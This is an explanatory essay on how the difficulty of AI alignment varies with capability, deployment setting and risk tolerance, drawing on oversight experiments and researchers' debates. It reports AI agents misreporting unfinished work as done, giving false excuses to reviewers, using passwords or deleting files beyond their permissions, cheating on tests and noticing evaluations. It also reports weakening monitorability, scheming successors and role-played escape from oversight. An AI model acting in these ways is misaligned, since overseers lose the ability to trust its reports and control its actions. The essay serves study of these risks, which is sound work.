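# Why the difficulty of AI alignment depends on capability level, use and acceptable risk

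## What does "how hard is alignment?" leave unsaid?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Journalists, officials and pollsters often ask AI researchers how hard the problem is, then compare the answers across people and years, assuming that everyone answered the same question.

Two researchers can agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers when asked how hard alignment is. Suppose both believe that an assistant about as good as a skilled professional, working under a person who reads everything it produces, is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Both also believe that a system better than any human, acting on its own, could well cause one. The researcher thinking of the assistant will say alignment is fairly easy, while the one thinking of the more powerful system will say it is very hard. Their answers would fall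 at opposite ends of a survey's scale, although they would have agreed if the question had named the system.

### What the word covers

The question is unclear partly because it doesn't define "alignment". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a narrow definition under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because Christiano's definition considers only its motive. Knowing more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned.

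Others define alignment by results. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described the research topic as how to build advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts a failure of safety as a failure at alignment, and says a full solution must also deliver the main benefits of superintelligence, a system vastly better than any expert at almost every cognitive task.

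The choice of definition changes how hard the problem looks. An AI that sincerely tries to help, but causes an accident because it doesn't know enough physics, is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Yudkowsky's. People who define alignment by outcomes include more in the problem, so they will tend to call it harder even if they hold the same beliefs about AI systems as everyone else. Outcomes are also poor evidence about motives. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

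Research that counts as progress under one definition of alignment can be objectionable under another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals: reliable performance of the tasks people set, avoidance of harmful social trends, and avoidance of a takeover by AI systems. A method that makes a language model invent fewer falsehoods is plainly an advance under the first ideal. A researcher worried about takeover may object to it unless other safeguards come with it, because it makes the system more competent, and a more competent system with bad aims is better at hiding them.

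Much current research uses a less demanding definition of alignment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so they work with the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This is close to the definition at the start of this section and clear enough to work with, but it does not specify which system has to behave as intended, in what circumstances, or how reliably.

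### Difficulty as a function

Those three gaps correspond to three quantities.

The capability level, c, is how well a system performs compared with skilled humans, overall or in a named domain. A human-level system is about as good as skilled humans at the relevant tasks. A superhuman system is better than the best of them, so people may be unable to check its work. On one finer scale, Google DeepMind's, which Jha and colleagues quote, a general system is "competent" when it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Researchers often have different levels in mind when they talk about alignment.

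The deployment setting, s, consists of a system's tasks, permissions, supervision and number of uses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a similar notion, the intended use case within a specific environment. But s must cover more than intended use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. The setting needs its own symbol because capability alone does not determine danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the same cyberattack capability can pose manageable risks in one context and intolerable ones in another, depending on the available defences and current threats.

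The risk threshold, r, is the highest residual risk that a person or institution accepts. Residual risk is the probability of a stated harm once all safety measures are in place. Engineering does not determine r. In its AI risk framework, the US standards institute NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and deliberately does not prescribe a level. Proposed thresholds for AI vary widely.

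The last quantity is safety effort, e, which is the work that people put into making the system safe, including research, training and testing. It is naturally measured in person-years. With the help of language models, *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) roughly estimates the effort at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe and about three and a half million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme.

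Now let R(c, s, e) be the residual risk from a system of capability c, in setting s, after safety effort e. The difficulty of alignment, D, is then

D(c, s, r) = the least e for which R(c, s, e) ≤ r.

In words, the difficulty is the least safety effort that brings the remaining risk down to a level someone is willing to accept. It depends on c, s and r, so the question "how hard is alignment?" has no fixed answer until all three are specified. A question that specifies all three is an indexed question.

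The formula simplifies both R and effort. Nobody can measure R for a system that does not exist yet, so in most discussions R is one person's best estimate, and people can disagree about it in good faith. Effort is also more than a single quantity. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the total work needed to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, roughly the same range as for steam-engine safety. But a government could not simply buy that work as it bought Apollo, because very few people can do it.

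Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) presents nearly the same relation as a diagram, with capability on the horizontal axis and the "safety tax", the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability, on the vertical axis. Each contour shows the tax that keeps risk within one fixed tolerance as capability grows. The diagram has no axis for the deployment setting, but it shows when the choice of risk threshold matters most. The contours run close together where engineers understand a hazard and extra safety is mostly a matter of redundancy, so a stricter threshold requires little extra investment. They lie far apart where people have little idea how hard the problem is, which Cotton-Barratt suggests may be the case for AI. If so, two people who share every belief about a system could still differ greatly over how much safety effort it requires, purely because one of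 them tolerates less risk.

The formula also helps clarify the claim that alignment is impossible. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment of autonomous robots is impossible in theory and in practice. They compare the designer's task to building a playground, where no design can prevent every fall but a good one keeps falls low and landings soft. In the formula, D is infinite when r is zero and may be finite for any r above zero. Großmann also argues that no one can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but allows that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted ones. Much of that argument concerns a particular s and a very strict r. Another part applies whatever r is, because the values by which people judge a system may shift as they live with AI, so an answer given today can go out of date.

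### Hard as in likely to fail

"Hard" is also commonly used to mean that people will probably fail at alignment, given the effort they are likely to make. This is a claim about R(c, s, e) with e set to the expected effort. It doesn't require a threshold for acceptable risk, but the speaker must still specify the capability level and setting, and must also forecast effort.

Someone can expect a high chance of failure and still think D is only moderate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that many readers misunderstand why he is pessimistic. He denied that his pessimism rests on the problem being extraordinarily difficult at a purely technical level, and said a big part of the reason was that almost nobody seemed to be working on the most central technical challenges.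 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). If that is right, a probability of failure means little unless the speaker also says how hard people are trying.

The two readings are linked if extra effort never raises the risk. In that case, the risk at the expected effort is at most r exactly when the required effort, D, is no more than the expected effort.

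### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose everyone in a room holds the same beliefs about four kinds of AI system. The figures below are invented. Each is the residual risk of the same catastrophe over the same period, assuming the safety effort everyone expects.

| System and setting | Risk of catastrophe (invented) | Aligned enough at a 1% threshold? | Aligned enough at a 10% threshold? |
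|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level, supervised | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Human-level, autonomous | 2% | No | Yes |
| Superhuman, supervised | 5% | No | Yes |
| Superhuman, autonomous | 30% | No | No |

One of the four cases is aligned enough at a threshold of 1%, and three are at a threshold of 10%. People could therefore disagree about whether alignment is on track entirely because they have different cases or thresholds in mind.

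The risk in one row is not enough to work out the risks in the others. Removing supervision multiplies the risk by 20 for the human-level system and by 6 for the superhuman one. Moving from human-level to superhuman multiplies it by 50 with supervision and by 15 without. The threshold r can be less exact, since any value from 5% up to just under 30% gives the same verdicts as 10%. People comparing answers may therefore need only a rough value of r, as long as it isn't near one of the risks in question.

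The table gives risks at only one level of effort, so finding D also requires knowing how quickly effort reduces risk. For illustration, we can make another invented assumption, that risk is inversely proportional to effort, so doubling the effort halves the risk. Reaching the 1% threshold then takes twice the expected effort for the autonomous human-level system, five times for the supervised superhuman one and thirty times for the autonomous superhuman one. At the 10% threshold, the autonomous superhuman system needs only three times the expected effort. But if more effort hardly reduced that system's risk, its D could be enormous, or infinite, even with the same numbers in the table.

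### What people do with the answers

Someone asked only "how hard is alignment?" has to picture some system in some setting, and will often do so by guessing what companies will build and how customers will use it. The system they picture is the reference system. Their answer therefore depends on an unstated forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces disagreement about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, to differing views of future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Only the tendency to behave well or badly is a matter of alignment in the narrow sense, since the other two are forecasts of capability and use.

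Researchers act on their answers to "how hard is alignment?" when they choose what to work on. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, as he expected current strategies to be enough. Other researchers in the same article call the oversight of systems smarter than humans the crucial unsolved problem. The disagreement between him and them is partly real, since Garriga-Alonso also believes that developers will be able to fail many times and learn from their mistakes. But a young researcher who hears only "easy" from one side and "hard" from the other cannot tell how much of the disagreement is real and how much is about wording.

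Judgements of progress have the same weakness. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that one class of misbehaviour by AI agents had fallen to essentially zero in the company's models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same essay describes aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Risk from the newest systems can rise even as alignment improves at a fixed capability and setting, because each new generation is more capable and people trust it with more.

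These omissions matter most in arguments about a pause. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that clear evidence that alignment is a problem on the scale of the Apollo program would justify far more funding, whereas evidence that it resembles P versus NP, or is impossible, would make an enforced pause the only rational course. MIRI, in a passage that Großmann quotes, calls for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". A government that adopted this rule would have to choose a capability level, a setting and a risk threshold before it could know when to end the halt.

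## Does alignment get harder as systems become more capable?

Some parts of alignment get harder as systems become more capable, and others get easier. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research set this out in a 2021 post that divided AI systems into three regimes: less capable than humans, roughly as capable, and wildly more capable. He thought discussions of alignment were often confused because researchers had different regimes in mind.

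People focus on different capability levels partly because they expect AI to develop differently. Some think it will be enough to align systems slightly smarter than people, which can then do the remaining research. Others think a method has to work for arbitrarily capable systems. People also fear different outcomes. Someone who worries that AI systems will take control of the future tends to think about human-level or superintelligent systems. Someone else may worry that humanity will miss out on AI's benefits, for instance because developers can build systems that answer questions persuasively but not ones that answer honestly. Shlegeris thought the human-level regime matters most for that second worry.

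### What gets easier and what gets harder

A weak system may do harm because it doesn't understand what people want. A superintelligent system would understand, since it could write better ethics papers than any human. It would also be good at learning about a dangerous environment without causing accidents, and at recognising when it was unsure. It might even be able to tell its operators whether any input would make it do something they disliked, which a human-level system might not know about itself. Shlegeris added that getting it to answer honestly could still be hard.

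Other aspects of alignment get harder. A capable system may plan to increase its own influence in ways that people cannot understand. Weak systems might make such plans too, but they could not carry them out unnoticed. A capable system may also reason with concepts that no human can grasp, so even the best possible explanation of a decision would not let anyone check it. Developers could insist on reasoning that people can follow, but their systems might then perform worse than their competitors'. One reader of the post said that hedge funds had already met this problem. The reader said that their most reliably profitable trading signals are the ones people understand least, because others can copy a signal that people can understand.

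Readers also challenged the optimistic half of the list. Shlegeris had originally listed harmful side effects among the problems that competence solves, but he removed them after Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a system can recognise a side effect without caring about it. A system built to make paperclips may know that people would consider their own extinction a bad side effect, and carry on regardless. Another reader pointed out that a system could become able to do something dangerous before it became able to do it safely, even if both abilities were far beyond ours. A third doubted that capable systems must understand themselves. He imagined a device that let a man in ancient Greece put questions to the whole of modern civilisation. The device would be wildly superhuman to that man, even though modern civilisation understands itself rather poorly.

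### Is the core problem the same at every level?

Alignment researcher John Wentworth rejected the idea that there are different alignment problems at different levels of capability. He calls it an alignment problem whenever someone asks a system for something and the system could have given them what they wanted but didn't, whether the system is a superintelligence or Google Maps. In his view, the core of the problem stays the same, and the main difference is how bad misalignment is.

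Wentworth also separated alignment from safety. Preventing an AI from doing anything very different from what it did in training may make it reasonably safe, but researchers learn little from this about how to align it. An advance in alignment lets people use more capable systems at the same level of safety, while other safety measures mostly trade capability for safety.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the core problem stays the same, at least as he used the word "alignment". He added that the solutions can change. Another reader gave the example of putting a human at some strategic spot, which often solves the problem for practical purposes when the system is weak but stops working when the human can no longer tell what the system is doing.

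Even if Wentworth is right, anyone asking how much safety effort a system needs has to specify its capability level. A more capable system with the same flaw is more likely to cause a catastrophe, so the residual risk, R, rises with capability, and the required effort, D, rises with it. If Shah is right, the level matters even more, because an easy method that works at one level may fail at the next, leaving only difficult ones or none. But "how hard is alignment?" can also mean whether anyone understands in principle how to make a system do what people want. On Wentworth's view, a researcher can reasonably give one answer to that question for every system.

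Greater capability may also change more than the stakes. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates several causes of rising risk. More capable systems will be better at sabotage, escape and seizing power, which fits Wentworth's account. People will also trust them with more work and check less of it, which is a change in deployment setting. But alignment itself may change too. More capable systems may be more likely to deceive their developers, because they can do more reasoning that nobody sees and because developers may train them in ways that encourage deception.

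The same essay gives one writer's guesses about the total risk if developers make no special effort to prevent it. It puts the risk at the equivalent of a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for AI systems that triple the speed of AI research, about 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for systems just capable enough to automate it fully. These guesses combine all the causes of risk, so we can't tell from them how much of the hundredfold increase comes from alignment becoming harder.

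### Why human checking weakens

Much of the expected difficulty comes from supervision. Carlsmith distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it, and suggests that large parts of alignment involve coping with changes in how much people can rely on checking outputs.

When a system is less capable than its supervisor, the supervisor can read its work, see what is wrong and correct the system through further training. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that overseeing such systems should not be very hard, because people can tell whether the system behaved well and improve their methods accordingly.

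A better system makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are harder to spot. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this with school mathematics problems. They used one AI model as the checker, hid the correct answers from it, and had it mark the work of progressively larger models. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers, but 55% of the wrong answers from a model 28 times larger, and the share then levelled off. The larger models made fewer errors, so the total number accepted did not necessarily rise. On harder problems, the checker accepted 42% of wrong answers, while much stronger checkers accepted between 5% and 9%. One of the stronger checkers did so partly by being too strict, rejecting 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

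Beyond some level of capability, people cannot tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing. If developers keep training the system on human ratings, they reward it for being convincing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explain that the errors left after such training tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Asking the same reviewers to read more carefully won't help much with errors they can't recognise.

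Unreliable checking also makes alignment research harder. Researchers now find out whether a safety technique works by reading what the model does before and after they apply it. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that once people no longer understand a model's actions, this work would feel like trying to improve a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

People could then check the process instead, for example by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of these properties is a model's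 need to write down its working when a problem is hard. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes.

Another way to evaluate a model is to examine its internal computations. Hubinger thinks this may remain more reliable than behavioral tests as models become more capable. He argues that a more capable model can behave better during a test, but it isn't clear that it can do so without thinking about the test, and those thoughts might be visible inside it.

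### What oversight experiments have found

Researchers can't yet test how well people supervise systems that are superhuman at everything, so they usually have a weaker AI model oversee a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with four games. In each, one or more models pursued a goal that an overseer model tried to block. The experimenters matched models of different abilities against each other and recorded how often each side won.

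The experimenters scored the models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. They then compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This let them estimate how much a gain in general ability improved a model's play in each role.

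They then calculated how well *nested* oversight would work. In this arrangement, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the most capable system. The table shows their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the last system.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who played better as general ability rose? | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
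|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer through group discussion | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | Overseers only | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model deliberately hid in a program | Both sides, adversaries more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Mainly overseers | 9.4% |

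These low success rates, which fall further for stronger systems, are estimates rather than direct observations. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of single games, then calculated the success rate of a whole chain by assuming that the steps were independent. Every step has to succeed, so small risks compound. If each of ten steps had a 90% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only about 35% of the time.

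More steps make each gap smaller, which can be worth the added risk. In a simple version of the model, where the game heavily favours the overseer and both sides' play improves in line with general ability, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points. When the adversary has the advantage at equal ability, a single step seems best, so nesting adds nothing.

The individual games are more encouraging than the final percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more general ability helped overseers but hardly helped adversaries. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better hidden. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that overseers must lose because the other side is smarter. However, oversight was unreliable in all four games.

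The games also differ greatly from real supervision. The adversaries were instructed to deceive the overseers, and they only role-played escaping. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Later experiments have focused on debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experimenters then added a critic, also played by the stronger model, that could agree or disagree with the solution. This improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

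The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. One of the successful judges solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5% for the stronger model. A large gap in ability can therefore help the overseer if people can use the stronger model's ability to find faults. However, five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and every problem had an answer that a computer could check.

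Human judges also benefit from debate but remain far from reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Hearing a single AI model argue for one answer did not help. Groups that took a weighted vote after the debate reached 65.3%.

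Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That fall could be due to chance. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

The best way to help an overseer may also depend on how weak the overseer is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this method improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made the stronger judges' results slightly worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training a model with a deliberately weakened judge made the judge's decisions much less reliable,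 and that letting the model reply to its critic made up for part of this loss.

How much a stronger checker helps also depends on the kind of task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a stronger checker was better at detecting errors on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the capability gap made no measurable difference, and a checker of the same size from another model family worked just as well.

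Oversight does not fail at a single rate as the capability gap grows. Companies also have not shown that these oversight methods work in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

### Aligning a researcher instead of a superintelligence

Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that present work is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. As a step toward aligning superintelligence, he wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it with the work more than they trust themselves. The model would then work out how to align more powerful systems.

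He thinks this is much easier, since human researchers can check work in their own field. He reasons that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too. He also expects the change to be gradual, so that developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. A few weeks earlier, alignment managers had said in an informal poll that they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

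Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear measure of success. Alignment research is itself a fuzzy task, but he believes much of it can be made measurable. For the rest, a model with poor judgement could try many ideas and replicate the interesting results many times.

Supporters of this approach can also argue that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself, because each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor. As AI systems do more work that needs checking, they can also do more of the checking. This is the hope behind nested oversight, which depends on every step succeeding.

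Hubinger supports the plan too, but thinks people still need to work on the hardest problems now. He thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned, and said in November 2025 that developers had not yet encountered the main problems expected to make alignment hard. He said people could still understand the actions of the models they were overseeing. Developers had seen misaligned behaviour, but in models that stated their bad intentions openly or revealed them in tests.

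Hubinger expects this to change as models become more capable. Training selects among the characters a model can play. A weak model can play a villainous AI from fiction, but is poor at acting as a real superintelligence would. A more capable model can do that convincingly, so training may come to favour such characters, and a misaligned one would be much better at hiding its misalignment. If he is right, capability affects both the kind of misalignment developers face and the damage it can do.

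Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward a system for gaining money and influence, and could turn it into an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training in order to protect those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, higher than for any other route he considered. In late 2025 he still thought it the most concerning route, and said developers had not yet done much training of this kind.

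An automated researcher may arrive too late to solve the hard problems. Hubinger thinks that people will still be doing much of the research when these problems appear, and that developers may have to solve some of them just to make the automated researcher trustworthy. People who have never worked on the problems would also struggle to judge its answers. Companies racing each other might not have time to wait for it to finish.

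Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the automated researcher is honest and competent. They suppose that each generation of AI agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents and the cycle repeats. A mistaken estimate could lead them to deploy a dangerous system while believing they had good evidence that it was safe.

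Individual studies could contain errors. Researchers can't safely let a powerful system loose to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to use indirect tests and interpret the results. This is a fuzzy task that people often get wrong, and AI agents may make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

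Errors could also enter when people combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be about 5%. These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to affect AI-written research more than human research, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. A reader of Leike's essay similarly objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one model would lose much of that protection.

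Leike's replications would catch accidental errors, but not errors that the replicating models share. His measures of progress have a similar weakness, because someone must still judge how much evidence a good score on an indirect test provides about a much more capable system. In most sciences, later experience exposes bad judgements, but here that might happen only after developers had deployed a misaligned system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay by an AISI researcher, argues that AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Researchers who want a more capable model can try something and see whether it works, while the most direct tests of alignment may be unsafe to run.

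None of this shows that Leike's plan will fail. Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible failure but don't estimate how likely it is, and they suggest experiments that could reduce the danger, such as having non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can check. But someone who calls alignment fairly easy with the human-level researcher in mind is judging only part of the problem. Their answer applies to superintelligence only if that researcher can reliably solve the rest and people can tell whether it has, which the critics doubt.

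### Human-level at what?

Models' abilities are uneven, but both sides also speak of "human-level" systems as though a model reached that level all at once. By late 2026, models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues note that models rival the best humans at tasks whose results a computer can check, but lag behind at creative writing and designing scientific experiments. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways.

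A single capability level, c, therefore hides differences between a model's skills. The same model can be superhuman at proving theorems but worse than a good graduate student at deciding which experiment to run. Leike's automated researcher would need to be good at both programming and judgement, and models have advanced much faster at programming. A model could pass for a human-level researcher on most of the work while being weakest at the part its critics worry about.

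The difficulty of checking a system's work also varies between tasks, and it doesn't depend only on how capable the system is. A fairly simple program can verify a proof written in a formal language, so a system can be far better than any human at mathematics without its proofs being any harder to check. In experiment design, by contrast, people may struggle to judge the work of a system that is no better than they are, just as they struggle to judge one another's.

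Anyone asking how hard it is to align a human-level system should therefore specify which tasks the system performs at that level. A theorem prover that passed human level some time ago would probably be far easier to align than an artificial scientist whose judgement matches a human expert's.

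## Does the answer depend on how a system is used?

The same system can be safe in one job and dangerous in another, because people give it different tasks, permissions and amounts of supervision. Joe Carlsmith allowed for this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He distinguished a system that never seeks unintended power on the inputs it actually receives from one that would not do so on any physically possible input.

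Suppose an AI office assistant would copy itself to an outside server if someone gave it administrator access to a data centre. The assistant is not safe on all possible inputs, but it may be safe on all the inputs it actually receives if nobody ever gives it that access. The company using it can prevent that access with a policy on who gets the passwords.

Safety on all possible inputs is far harder to achieve. Developers can correct a system only on the inputs they think to try, and hope the corrections carry over to the rest, including prompts written by attackers and situations nobody can safely stage, such as a real opportunity to seize a company's servers. Safety on all inputs is also far harder to show, because no number of good responses can rule out a bad one on an untested input.

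Developers can at least sample the inputs a system actually receives. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That figure applies only to use that resembles the sample.

Even this weaker standard is demanding, because it covers future inputs as well as current ones. AI agents also create some of their own inputs, such as the notes they write for later and the files they choose to open. And people tend to trust a system with more once it has behaved well. Carlsmith used this weaker standard when he argued that alignment might be hard.

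### Are current models aligned?

Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned". Five months later, in April 2026, Redwood Research published Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Both men knew Anthropic's Claude models well, and much of their disagreement comes from how people use the models.

Some of the best evidence for the favourable view comes from automated auditing, which Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers give one AI model, the auditing agent, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that a model can prevent only by harming people. The auditing agent then tries to get a second model, the target, to misbehave. A third model, the judge, reads what happened and rates the target's behaviour. Ratings from many scenarios give an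 overall score.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

Models may behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested. The resulting model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike therefore thinks test awareness explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models, though he makes no claim about other companies' models.

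Audits of this kind can miss more ordinary failures. A scenario that tests whether a model will harm people to avoid shutdown is very different from a long programming job in which the model does two-thirds of the work and reports that it has finished.

### What Greenblatt found

Greenblatt kept seeing this sort of failure. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving several agents to work for long periods without him. Many of his tasks were near the limit of what the models could do, and no simple program could check the results.

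In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its tasks could run concurrently and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did no testing and called the result an "additive approach". The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. Another time, an agent ran a setup script that failed, then told him the job was done.

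Several features of the setting made such behaviour more likely:

- **Difficulty and checking.** Cheating was much more common on very hard tasks with no clear automatic score. On some groups of tasks, Greenblatt saw it well over half the time.
- **Length.** Opus 4.5 often stopped early as it approached the limit on how much text it could work with at once. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as large, and usually lasted longer before doing this.
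- **Supervision.** The models responded to even a hint from a human user, but often made excuses to an AI reviewer, such as time limits that did not exist.
- **Permissions.** On difficult tasks, models sometimes used passwords they shouldn't have, deleted files or crossed security boundaries. Greenblatt saw some of this himself, but less than the other problems he described.

Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. A programmer who reads every change could therefore call Opus 4.6 well aligned while Greenblatt calls it misaligned, and both could be right about what they had seen.

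### What the setting doesn't explain

Greenblatt thinks the unusual way he uses Anthropic's models explains only part of the gap between his experience and the company's favourable descriptions of them. He thinks Anthropic has also overfitted to its own metrics and in-house experience. He suggests that commercial pressure to understate problems, or some other bias, may account for the rest. He doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

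Overfitting would be a problem even for people who use a model for ordinary tasks. If developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a set of tests, its scores may improve more than its behaviour elsewhere, even on tasks similar to the tests. Commercial pressure could also lead a company to describe its model too favourably, whatever the model is used for.

The setting also doesn't explain why the models have these habits. Greenblatt thinks training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, because graders could not reliably tell good work from bad on hard-to-check tasks. Similar tasks in real use then bring out the habits. He sees no sign of coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage.

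AISI also attributed cheating substantially to the techniques used in training, "and not just raw capability", in a passage quoted by The Decoder. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the institute gave each model 475 runs of its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

Greenblatt's evidence is limited because it consists mostly of his own impressions as an experienced user, and he couldn't always tell bad behaviour from lack of ability. He saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he can't tell how much of the increase came from the model, because he had started giving the models harder, less checkable work at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

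Even comparing models on the same tasks may not be fair. Greenblatt argues that models misbehave most near the limit of their abilities, and this limit moves as they improve. A new model may look better aligned on last year's tasks because they are now easy for it. Whether alignment has improved can then depend on whether "the same setting" means the same tasks or tasks equally hard for each model.

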